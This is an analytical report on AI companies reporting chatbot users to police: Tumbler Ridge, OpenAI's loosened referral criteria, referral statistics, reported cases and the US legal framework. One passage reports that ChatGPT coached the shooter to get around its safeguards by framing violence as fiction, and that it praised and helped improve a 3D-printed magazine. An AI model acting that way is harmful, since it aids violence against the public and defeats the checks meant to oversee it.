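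Opponents of police involvement can accept all of this and still object. Someone who is in no state to decide whether to live may still be able to decide whom to tell. A person who has been through an involuntary hold may have good reasons for not wanting another. And many people who write about suicide have not decided to die and only want to talk about it in what they believe is a private conversation.

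The case for notifying a contact is much stronger than the case for calling the police, because the user has already decided whom to tell. Calling the police is easiest to justify when the user asks for help or says an attempt is under way. Waiting for a friend to read an email would then be hard to defend, but OpenAI's August 2025 statement made no exception for such emergencies. Calling the police is hardest to justify when a reviewer is only predicting an attempt.

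OpenAI could settle more of these cases in advance by asking every adult at sign-up whether it should notify a contact, call emergency services or do neither. Some would choose neither, perhaps after careful thought or perhaps because they believe nobody would want to be called, and OpenAI could not tell which from the answer alone.

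## When threats against others are reported to police

OpenAI is reluctant to call the police about users who may harm themselves. If a user may harm someone else, the company can make a police referral, which means reporting the user to law enforcement without a government request. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for these referrals since 2025. It says it would now report a user whom it banned but did not report in June 2025, eight months before she killed eight people.

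### The threshold in August 2025

OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Mother Jones, 2026).

This was a high threshold, because a reviewer had to expect serious injury or death to happen soon. Even when a case met it, OpenAI said only that it "may" make a report. It did not define "imminent". Most readers would take the word to mean hours or days, but a person can plan a school shooting for months.

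By the time OpenAI published this rule, it had already made its decision about the user in Tumbler Ridge.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI detected her account through its checks for "furtherance of violent activities" and that staff then reviewed it.

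About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and some recommended doing so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account, but management decided not to contact the police.

The company and the victims' lawyers disagree about who made that decision. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed 30 more suits in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their claim that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The September plaintiffs also say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris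 Lehane, overruled the investigators. The lawyers make part of this claim "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but can't yet prove it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. The statements Bond quotes cover who made the decision and why, but not whether investigators had recommended a report.

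After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public following the attack.

Mother Jones published two reports on her chats in the autumn of 2026. According to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*, Mother Jones found that she kept discussing firearms, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings until February 2026. In September 2025 she showed ChatGPT a photo of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. The chatbot called it "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

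ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to the first Mother Jones report. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the Mother Jones report did not describe its sources. The magazine's reporter has since said he has copies of the chats, according to Western Standard. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

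On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the RCMP two days after the attack. The Wall Street Journal made the June ban public more than a week later.

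### The letter to Canada and Altman's apology

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 but had since made its criteria more flexible. She wrote that if the company discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police.

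O'Leary dated part of this change to "several months ago", when OpenAI began working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on the criteria. The new criteria may therefore have been in use before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have checked whether any accounts it had recently banned for violence now qualified for a report. Staff had already read those conversations, so this would have been far less work than finding new cases. O'Leary did not mention such a review.

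She did promise that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for the Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who return. Its existing system for catching them had missed Van Rootselaar's second account. She also promised that the company would periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence and be more open about its reports to police.

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. He wrote that "words can never be enough" but that an apology was necessary, according to Fortune (2026). David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient". His government later sued OpenAI.

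### How the criteria changed

OpenAI published its current wording on 28 April 2026, in the community safety post.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not state them |
| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
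| What OpenAI does | "may refer it to law enforcement" | "we notify law enforcement" |

OpenAI no longer says the harm must be serious and physical, though it may have left those words out for brevity. The change concerning the target, means and timing of a planned attack matters more. The August post didn't require a user to state these details, but O'Leary's reference to "planning" suggests reviewers had been looking for something close to a plan.

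OpenAI kept the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its policy. If a user doesn't have to mention a time, reviewers have to infer one from something else, such as a recently bought gun. The chats that OpenAI says it would now report came eight months before the attack. Perhaps they pointed to an earlier attack that never happened. If not, OpenAI now seems to use "imminent" for danger that is serious but may be months away.

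### Attacks planned partly elsewhere

The looser criteria can catch people who do only some of their planning with a chatbot. Someone might ask ChatGPT about a building, but get a gun from a relative and never write down a date. A company that required a target, a weapon and a time before alerting police would miss that person.

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 shows how scattered the evidence can be. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, asked what happens in court to school shooters and asked when the student union would be busiest. Mother Jones takes these details from chat logs that WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained and analysed. None of these messages is a threat, and a student could have an innocent reason for any one of them, but together they suggest a place and perhaps a time for an attack.

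Ikner also asked how to operate his gun about three minutes before he started firing. By then, no report could have reached the police in time to help, so the looser criteria would have helped only if reviewers had connected his earlier questions. OpenAI says that after learning of the attack, it identified an account it believed was his and then gave the information to the police.

In a case in Finland, there was more time to alert police. A teenage boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to a CNN report that Mother Jones cites. He made hundreds of queries, some of them about mass killings and hiding evidence.

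Looser criteria don't help with conversations that nobody reviews. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers' business plans. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor those accounts for safety, but a source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that there was "probably no visibility" into violent talk on them. A threat assessment specialist told the magazine that most of his half-dozen recent cases involving chatbots carried a risk of workplace violence. He did not say whether the people in those cases had used work accounts.

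### Reports based on a prediction

Under the newer criteria, OpenAI may report people for what its reviewers think they might do. For example, a man might tell ChatGPT most evenings that he hates his manager, and also ask about hunting rifles, without making a threat or naming a day. A reviewer looking for a plan would probably close the case, but one looking for risk might report him. Police could then come to his home even if he was only having a bad month at work and hunted as a hobby.

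Planned attacks are so rare that even careful reviewers will report some harmless people, and they will report more when a stated plan is no longer required. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate who used to investigate violent extremism for the FBI, told Mother Jones that this sort of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police often respond badly to the reports. He also thinks companies should be liable when a chatbot encourages violence.

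OpenAI's reviewers also know the man only through his activity on ChatGPT. Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and law enforcement expertise, gather information from different parts of someone's life before deciding what to do. They might learn from the man's wife that he has calmed down, or from a colleague that he has started following the manager home. A report to such a team would probably do less harm than one that sends patrol officers to his home, but OpenAI promises in its April text only to notify "law enforcement".

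OpenAI's incentives have also changed. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations often talk themselves out of reporting a worrying person because they dread making a wrongful report. OpenAI made a similar argument after Tumbler Ridge, citing the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. It now faces 37 lawsuits from victims and their families over a report it didn't make. A harmless user it reports may never find out why the police came, and so can't easily complain. Some of OpenAI's reviewers will presumably make reports they would once have decided against, even where the written criteria don't require it.

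### What police already knew about the shooter

A police report could plausibly have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, as the plaintiffs in the lawsuits assume, but this is far from certain because the police already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They also once confiscated guns from the home and later returned them, though the authorities say she did not use those guns in the attack. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation.

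On the day of the shooting she took two guns from her home, according to a New York Times article reposted by Edelson, the law firm representing the victims. A report from OpenAI in June 2025 would have given the police a reason to return to the home, eight months before the shooting. They could have asked her family what guns were in the house and told her doctors what she had been writing. The police had already taken guns from that address, so a report about gun violence would also have seemed more serious to them.

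But officers who knew about the fire had not prevented the attack either. A tip about violent scenarios, with no target or date, might have led to only one visit. She could have told the officers the scenarios were fiction, then stopped writing about them anywhere a company might look. A report would have had a real chance of stopping her, but nobody can say how large.

The second account may have offered a better chance for police to intervene. If Mother Jones's reporting is accurate, she described scenarios to ChatGPT in June, but by September 2025 she was showing it a gun part she had made. Western Standard calls such parts illegal, so the police might have had an offence to investigate. OpenAI's failure to notice that she had come back may therefore have mattered more than its decision in June.

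Much of the evidence is still not public. In July the RCMP described its investigation as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*, 2026). In September British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until the June chats are public, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI misapplied its old criteria or the criteria were too strict.

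### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, from a service with roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a summary by the news aggregator Inshorts, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, at least 27 times as many as before.

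ChatGPT's audience grew by about half in the year to September 2026, so new users account for little of the increase. The looser criteria probably account for a good part of it. OpenAI may also have improved its detection or hired more reviewers, and more people may be writing about violence. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure is second-hand and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of cases.

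OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret by itself. The company gave no breakdown and, as Bot Mutiny notes, no number for any earlier quarter. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but it chose those examples itself and would naturally choose successes.

The Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, should contain more detailed figures on police reports, and OpenAI plans to update it every six months. It is due about a year after February 2026, when O'Leary promised Canada greater openness about police reports.

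### Government requests for user data

In a referral, OpenAI tells the police about someone they may never have heard of. Referrals are separate from government requests, in which an agency asks OpenAI for data about an account it already has in mind. The agency must identify the account, the records it wants and the period they cover (OpenAI, 2025).

The company divides these requests into three types. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover details like a user's name, email address and payments. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what the user and ChatGPT wrote and any uploaded files. In an emergency request, the police ask for data because someone may die or be seriously injured.

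| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's half-yearly report and the 2026 figures from its *Trust & transparency*. In total, requests rose from 309 to 794. The 2025 figures leave out American national security requests, which the law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for late 2025.

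OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025, and does not explain what happened with the other nine. It may have doubted that the emergencies were real or had no matching account.

Police made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the following three months. So when a user's chats suggest danger to others, the company now seems much more likely to contact the police than the reverse. The two counts can overlap, because officers who receive a referral may return with a warrant for the rest of the chats.

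OpenAI also sent 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. A headline about how often OpenAI "reports users" could be based on this number or on the far smaller number of referrals, 200.

### The numbers needed to judge the policy

A bare count of referrals can't show whether the looser criteria make people safer. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report would be much more useful if it included these figures:

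- how many conversations reviewers assessed for violence, and how many of those users OpenAI reported
- how long each report took, counted from the automated flag
- how many reported users had stated a plan, and how many OpenAI reported on a prediction
- how many of them were under 18, and which countries they lived in
- what the police found, including weapons, charges and cases they closed as harmless
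- how many users attacked someone after reviewers had decided not to report them

A company would least like to publish the last figure, but without it readers would see only the cases OpenAI chose to report. A count of referrals for 2025, for example, would not have included Van Rootselaar.

OpenAI would need help from the police to learn how cases turned out, and some outcomes would stay ambiguous. Independent threat assessment specialists could review a sample of reported and unreported cases without knowing what OpenAI had decided. If they often disagreed with the company, that would reveal a problem before anyone was hurt. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

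Even with complete figures, it would be hard to judge whether the referrals were justified. Suppose that, of 200 hypothetical referrals, 10 led officers to someone with a weapon and a plan, and 190 led them to people who posed no danger. Many people would accept that outcome if the 190 had only a short conversation with officers on the doorstep, but fewer would if some of them lost their jobs, spent a night in a cell or met armed officers during a breakdown.

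## What happens after a report to police

OpenAI has not said how its 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 turned out. More is known about five cases that reached the press that year. One involved a ChatGPT user, who pleaded guilty, and the other four involved users of Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic. At last report, two of the Claude users faced felony charges that no court had yet tested, and police had not charged the other two.

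### A guilty plea over ChatGPT messages

In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned into plans to kidnap, rape and kill his 21-year-old former girlfriend, according to Gazeta News' *Homem da Flórida é denunciado ao FBI após relatar ao ChatGPT planos* (2026), which relays court records from the Palm Beach Post. He mentioned the location of her classes and a gym car park. He told ChatGPT he was tracking her schedule and had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, according to the arrest affidavit quoted in Infobae's *Condenan a hombre de Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026).

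OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, the FBI gave the county sheriff's office about two months of his messages. Deputies then visited his former girlfriend. She told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction, and that he kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him. She had saved screenshots of his threats. A deputy who read the ChatGPT messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them, not "vague emotional outbursts", according to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*.

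On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison. Under a deal that his former girlfriend accepted, the judge gave him eight years' probation and no formal conviction. He has to wear an electronic monitor for two years, get mental health treatment and stay away from her and from guns. His lawyer said he had never owned a gun.

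This case supports police referrals more strongly than the other four. OpenAI's report led deputies to a frightened woman who had her own evidence, so they did not have to rely on what a stranger had typed to a chatbot.

### Two arrests over Claude chats

The San Antonio case is the least documented. Someone asked "an Anthropic AI chat" about shooting at a nearby elementary school on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The FBI alerted local police, who arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) gives his bail as $250,000. Anthropic presumably told the FBI, but the coverage does not establish this or whether police found a weapon.

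A 30-year-old woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" office immediately. The next night she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had a new gun, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's human reviewers reported them to law enforcement.

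Deputies arrested her at home on 30 September without incident. Sheriff Carmine Marceno told a local station that she later said she used AI like a "diary", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She also denied that she meant to attack anyone, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. News reports don't mention whether deputies found the gun. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat, punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. No outcome has been reported.

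### When the company is the target

In the other two cases, Anthropic reported threats against itself. A San Francisco man told Claude on 14 August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account and reported him to the city's police four days later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026), which relays a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained. As of 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him. It is unclear whether they found a rifle.

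On 24 November a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to ship explosives there as cargo. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. Officers traced his internet address to a flat outside Seoul and searched it on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives, and he told them he had been "just swearing at it as a joke", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026).

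Police decided on the spot that the South Korean man posed no danger, but reports differ on whether the case is closed. Police said it was, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*. Freedom Bunker, citing the Korea Herald, reported that police were still reviewing whether they could charge him. Both may be true if police had finished the safety check but not the legal review.

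Anthropic has reason to take such threats seriously. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby in April and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. Police charged a man with attempted murder after someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house; he pleaded not guilty.

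Any business would report a customer who threatened to bomb it, but Anthropic also decides which chats its staff read and what the police receive. The company would find it hard to assess a threat to its own employees as calmly as one to a stranger. It has not explained what criteria led it to report the South Korean man, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Without knowing those criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have treated an equally implausible threat to another company the same way.

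### How quickly police acted

| User | Date of message | Next known step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user, Florida | From March | FBI gives the messages to the sheriff in May | About two months |
| San Antonio | 11 August | Arrest by 1 September | Up to three weeks |
| San Francisco | 14 August | Anthropic tells police on 18 August | Four days |
| Lee County, Florida | 26 September | Arrest on 30 September | Four days |
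| South Korea | 24 November | Search on 2 December | Eight days |

These gaps are long for threats that are supposed to be imminent. If the woman in Lee County had meant what she wrote at 5:10 that morning, deputies would have come four days too late. In most cases it is unclear how much of the delay was the company's. In the South Korean case, Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, according to reports citing police, so authorities presumably spent most of the eight days passing the case between the two countries and finding the man.

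A late report may not stop an attack, but prosecutors can still use it as evidence.

### Whether a chatbot counts as an audience

The Lee County charge rests on Florida Statute 836.10, which makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written or electronic threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, according to Business Today. The law applies only if the threat is sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Claude is not a person, so it is uncertain whether text written only to Claude qualifies.

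On the broad reading, it does, because the word "may" suggests that somebody only has to be able to see the message, whether or not the writer wanted them to. Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats, and in this case they did. Arab 48's *محادثة مع "كلود" تنتهي باعتقال امرأة في فلوريدا* (2026) points out that the law also isn't limited to threats sent directly to the target. It would therefore not matter that the sheriff's office never received the messages.

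The narrow reading relies on the words "send, post or transmit", which suggest that the writer is communicating with other people. Someone who writes a threat in a diary is not sending it, even if a relative could read it. The woman was typing to software, and a person saw her words only because Anthropic's system flagged them.

Other Florida cases fit the statute more easily. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement announced the arrest of a YouTube user accused of threatening a mass killing, and said agents had seized a rifle and 126 rounds of ammunition from his home (FDLE, 2020). In November 2026 police arrested a man accused of emailing death threats to the Miami-Dade sheriff's official address, according to CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz*. An email to a sheriff has a human recipient, whatever the sender meant by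 it. The man has pleaded not guilty.

The broad reading probably fits the text of the law better, but it has an odd result. The offence requires a viewer, and Anthropic's safety review would provide one, so the same sentence might be legal if she had typed it into a program that ran only on her laptop. The broad reading could also cover a private note in an online document if the provider's staff could open it.

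Prosecutors might argue that she expected someone to read what she wrote, since "last chance" sounds addressed to someone. She may equally have been swearing at Claude, as the South Korean man says he was. Marceno's warning that users are "never truly anonymous" doesn't show which is true, because a user can know that Anthropic has her name and email address and still believe that nobody reads what she writes.

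News coverage so far mentions no ruling on the question. The ChatGPT user was charged under the same statute, but he pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide whether his messages to a chatbot were enough. He had also sent threatening messages to his former girlfriend.

South Korean police face a similar problem under a law against making public threats. It covers threats to harm an unspecified number of people and carries up to five years in prison, according to Choi (2025), in *Man turns himself in for posting bomb threat against game developer*. Police have used it against people who posted bomb threats on a web forum and under a YouTube video. An official told Choi that such posts are a serious crime, even when the person has no intention of acting, because they create public anxiety. Unlike a public post, a message to Claude alarms nobody until a reviewer reads it.

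The South Korean man wrote "your headquarters", which makes his message look more like a letter to the company than a diary entry. On the narrow reading, he might be easier to charge than the woman in Florida, although he seems to have been much less dangerous.

### From preventing harm to punishing words

OpenAI justifies its police referrals by the need to stop an attack, and Anthropic's emergency policy also refers to imminent physical harm. Once police have the chats, they may consider not only whether the user is dangerous but also whether the messages themselves were a crime. In the South Korean case, officers decided in one visit that the man was harmless, but by some accounts he could still be charged.

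The Lee County Sheriff's Office has previously punished a threat that it did not believe. In 2022 it arrested a 10-year-old over a text message about a school shooting. "This child made a fake threat, and now he's experiencing real consequences," Marceno said, according to WINK News' *arrest made after school shooting threat at patriot elementary in cape coral* (2022). There is a case for punishing fake threats that reach other people, because parents keep their children at home and police have to search the building even if the author was joking. That case is weaker for a threat in a private chat that only the company's reviewers saw before the police did.

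Suppose a man furious about a traffic stop tells a chatbot he is going to shoot the officer. He has no gun and has forgotten about it by morning. If police come only to prevent harm, the visit should end once they believe he was venting. That explanation may not help much if they treat the message as an offence, because the law punishes threats as well as attacks. He could need a lawyer and lose his job before a court decides whether telling a chatbot counts as communicating a threat.

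A man reported to police may also have trouble showing what he meant. The ChatGPT logs that the Florida deputies received did not include the chatbot's replies, and it is unclear whether Anthropic sent Claude's replies to the FBI in the South Korean case. Without the replies, a sentence that looks like a plan might have been an answer to a question or part of a story the chatbot had started. In the Florida case, the former girlfriend's screenshots made the missing replies less important. A man who had only vented to a chatbot would have no such outside evidence for or against him.

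Prosecution can still protect people. The court put an electronic monitor on the ChatGPT user and ordered him to stay away from guns, which a welfare check could not have done. Those orders probably help his former girlfriend more than a deputy's assurance that he seemed calm. But the stalking charge might have supported similar orders without treating what he typed to ChatGPT as a crime. Requiring a court to review chats before prosecutors use them would also help keep prevention separate from punishment.

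### The cases that never reach the press

Three of these five users faced charges, but these cases can't show how often reports lead to charges, because arrests leave public records and get news coverage that a short talk with police at the door usually doesn't. The San Francisco case is public only because a newspaper obtained the police report.

Anthropic has made other reports. In June its security staff told police about an Oklahoma man who was seeking a refund and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol, according to police records that The Wall Street Journal saw. Freedom Bunker cites an American Prospect report that Anthropic's security team routinely reports threats to police departments around the country. Anthropic's report on government requests for late 2025 leaves out the referrals the company makes itself, as Tom's Hardware notes, so outsiders can't tell what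 share of those referrals these cases represent.

Even the strongest of these cases does not prove that a report prevented an attack. The ChatGPT user admitted stalking and threatening his former girlfriend, but even without the report, he might have given up or she might have taken her screenshots to the police.

False alarms are probably even easier to miss. The South Korean search became international news because the man had threatened a famous AI company and police had a tactical unit ready. If he had threatened a relative and two local officers had visited him, he would have had little reason to tell a reporter.

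The one ChatGPT case also predates the third quarter, because OpenAI had reported the man by May. So none of these five users is among the referrals OpenAI has counted publicly.

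## What the law allows and requires

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make the police reports described so far. American law generally lets a company report a user in an emergency but rarely requires it to. Courts have barely begun to decide whether victims or users can sue a company for reporting or not reporting.

### The emergency disclosure exception

The main federal rule is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what email services and other communications providers may disclose about their customers. A provider may not knowingly disclose the contents of a stored communication unless an exception applies. The emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8), lets a provider disclose contents to a "governmental entity". The provider must believe in good faith that an emergency could kill or seriously injure "any person" and that it needs to disclose the contents "without delay", according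 to the text published by FindLaw. A matching exception covers customer records, such as a name or address.

Good faith means that the company's honest belief matters, even if it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI could report a novelist by mistake without breaking the Act, provided its staff really believed there was an emergency. But it could disclose only communications "relating to the emergency", which are hard to pick out of a chat history that runs for months.

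Because "any person" includes the user, the Act would let OpenAI report a suicidal adult to the police. OpenAI's reluctance to do so is a matter of company policy.

The words "without delay" are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's looser criteria for threats to others. The company says it would now report chats like those that came eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. The longer the likely gap between a message and any violence, the harder it is to argue that police need the message immediately.

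Other exceptions may cover some of these reports. A provider can disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which probably gives Anthropic a simpler basis for reporting threats to blow up its headquarters. A provider can also disclose contents with the user's consent.

Consent matters most for alerts to parents and trusted contacts, because the emergency exception covers only disclosures to government. OpenAI does not quote messages in these alerts, but federal law defines "contents" to include information about a message's substance or meaning. A notice that a teenager has written about self-harm might therefore count as contents. If so, OpenAI would presumably rely on the consent users gave when they linked their accounts or named a contact.

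It is also less clear whether a company can use the emergency exception to send chats directly to foreign police, such as Canada's, because the Act deals with foreign governments in a separate exception for orders under certain international agreements.

The Act also requires the US attorney general to report to Congress each year on how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. The report must summarise the basis for disclosures in investigations that closed without charges. It would include disclosures to the FBI, which is part of the department, but not those that companies send directly to local police.

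### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Companies refer users to police under a legal framework built for email and messaging (Christakis, 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*). A ChatGPT user writes to a company's software rather than to another person, so it is uncertain whether the Act applies.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers chatbot conversations. Courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer answers. By the same reasoning, she says, the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies are protected contents. She also cites a federal warrant application for OpenAI data that relied on the Act, though she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. Lawyers on a panel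 summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

In 2024, however, a California appeals court held in a murder case involving social media data that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act's limits because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. OpenAI may be in a similar position, since it pays contractors to read excerpts from real chats to improve ChatGPT. EFF, a digital rights group, urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that customers can reasonably expect privacy even when a provider has access to their messages.

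An emergency report to American police seems lawful whether or not the Act covers chatbots, because the Act has an exception for emergencies and a company outside the Act doesn't need one. Coverage matters much more to users. Without the Act, they would lose a federal barrier against disclosure when there is no emergency, and would depend more on state privacy laws and the company's own promises. They might also lose protection in private lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer argues that the Act probably stops litigants from using civil subpoenas to get chats from an AI provider.

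### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known legal duty to act on a threat comes from a killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he should be confined and notified the campus police, orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to avoid Tarasoff, but he then killed her.

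Her parents sued, arguing that the doctors and police should have warned the family or confined Poddar. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state supreme court held that therapists have a duty to protect. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. This account comes from Anat Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026).

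California put the rule into statute in 1985. Section 43.92 of the Civil Code limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Chatbot companies don't have a similarly clear way to protect themselves from lawsuits.

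Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that merely permit it. The other four recognise no such duty.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also permits but does not require disclosure. When a threat is serious and imminent, a health provider can break confidentiality to tell someone who is able to prevent the harm. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because the company behind it is not a health provider.

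| Rule | Who it applies to | Danger | Who they can tell | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure exception | Communications providers | Emergency involving death or serious physical injury | Government bodies | Permits disclosure |
| HIPAA threat rule | Health providers and others under HIPAA | Serious and imminent threat | People able to prevent the harm | Permits disclosure |
| Civil Code 43.92 | Psychotherapists in California | Serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police | Sets limits on a duty |

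Cheon and colleagues found that all American rules for breaking confidentiality require serious harm and a judgement based on facts or good faith, but only California's require an identifiable target. OpenAI's criteria don't require the user to name one. The company might therefore report a user when a California therapist would have no duty to act.

### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

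Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should have a narrow version of this duty. A company that has special knowledge of a serious threat and can act on it should have to take reasonable steps. She would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have flagged as potentially dangerous. Courts could then ask whether the company's staff acted reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

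She also argues that the duty might be easier to apply to chatbots than to therapy, because technology companies have weaker obligations of confidentiality. This is the least convincing part of her case. Disclosure can harm users who confide in ChatGPT just as much as it harms patients who confide in a doctor, and their weaker legal protection so far is a poor reason to expose them further.

Lior acknowledges several difficulties. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and an AI company's reviewers may have less expertise. Poddar named his victim, but many chatbot users talk about violence without naming anyone. A broad duty could encourage companies to search private conversations more aggressively, or to stop looking so that they could claim ignorance, though Lior thinks courts would probably reject that defense.

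Nunnelley (2026), in *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge*, objects to comparing chatbots with therapists because a therapist's professional reporting duties do not apply to a chatbot. Practical differences support her objection. A therapist worried about a patient can arrange hospital treatment, while a company's reviewer has much cruder options, such as banning the account or calling the police. A therapist also has a limited number of patients, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users.

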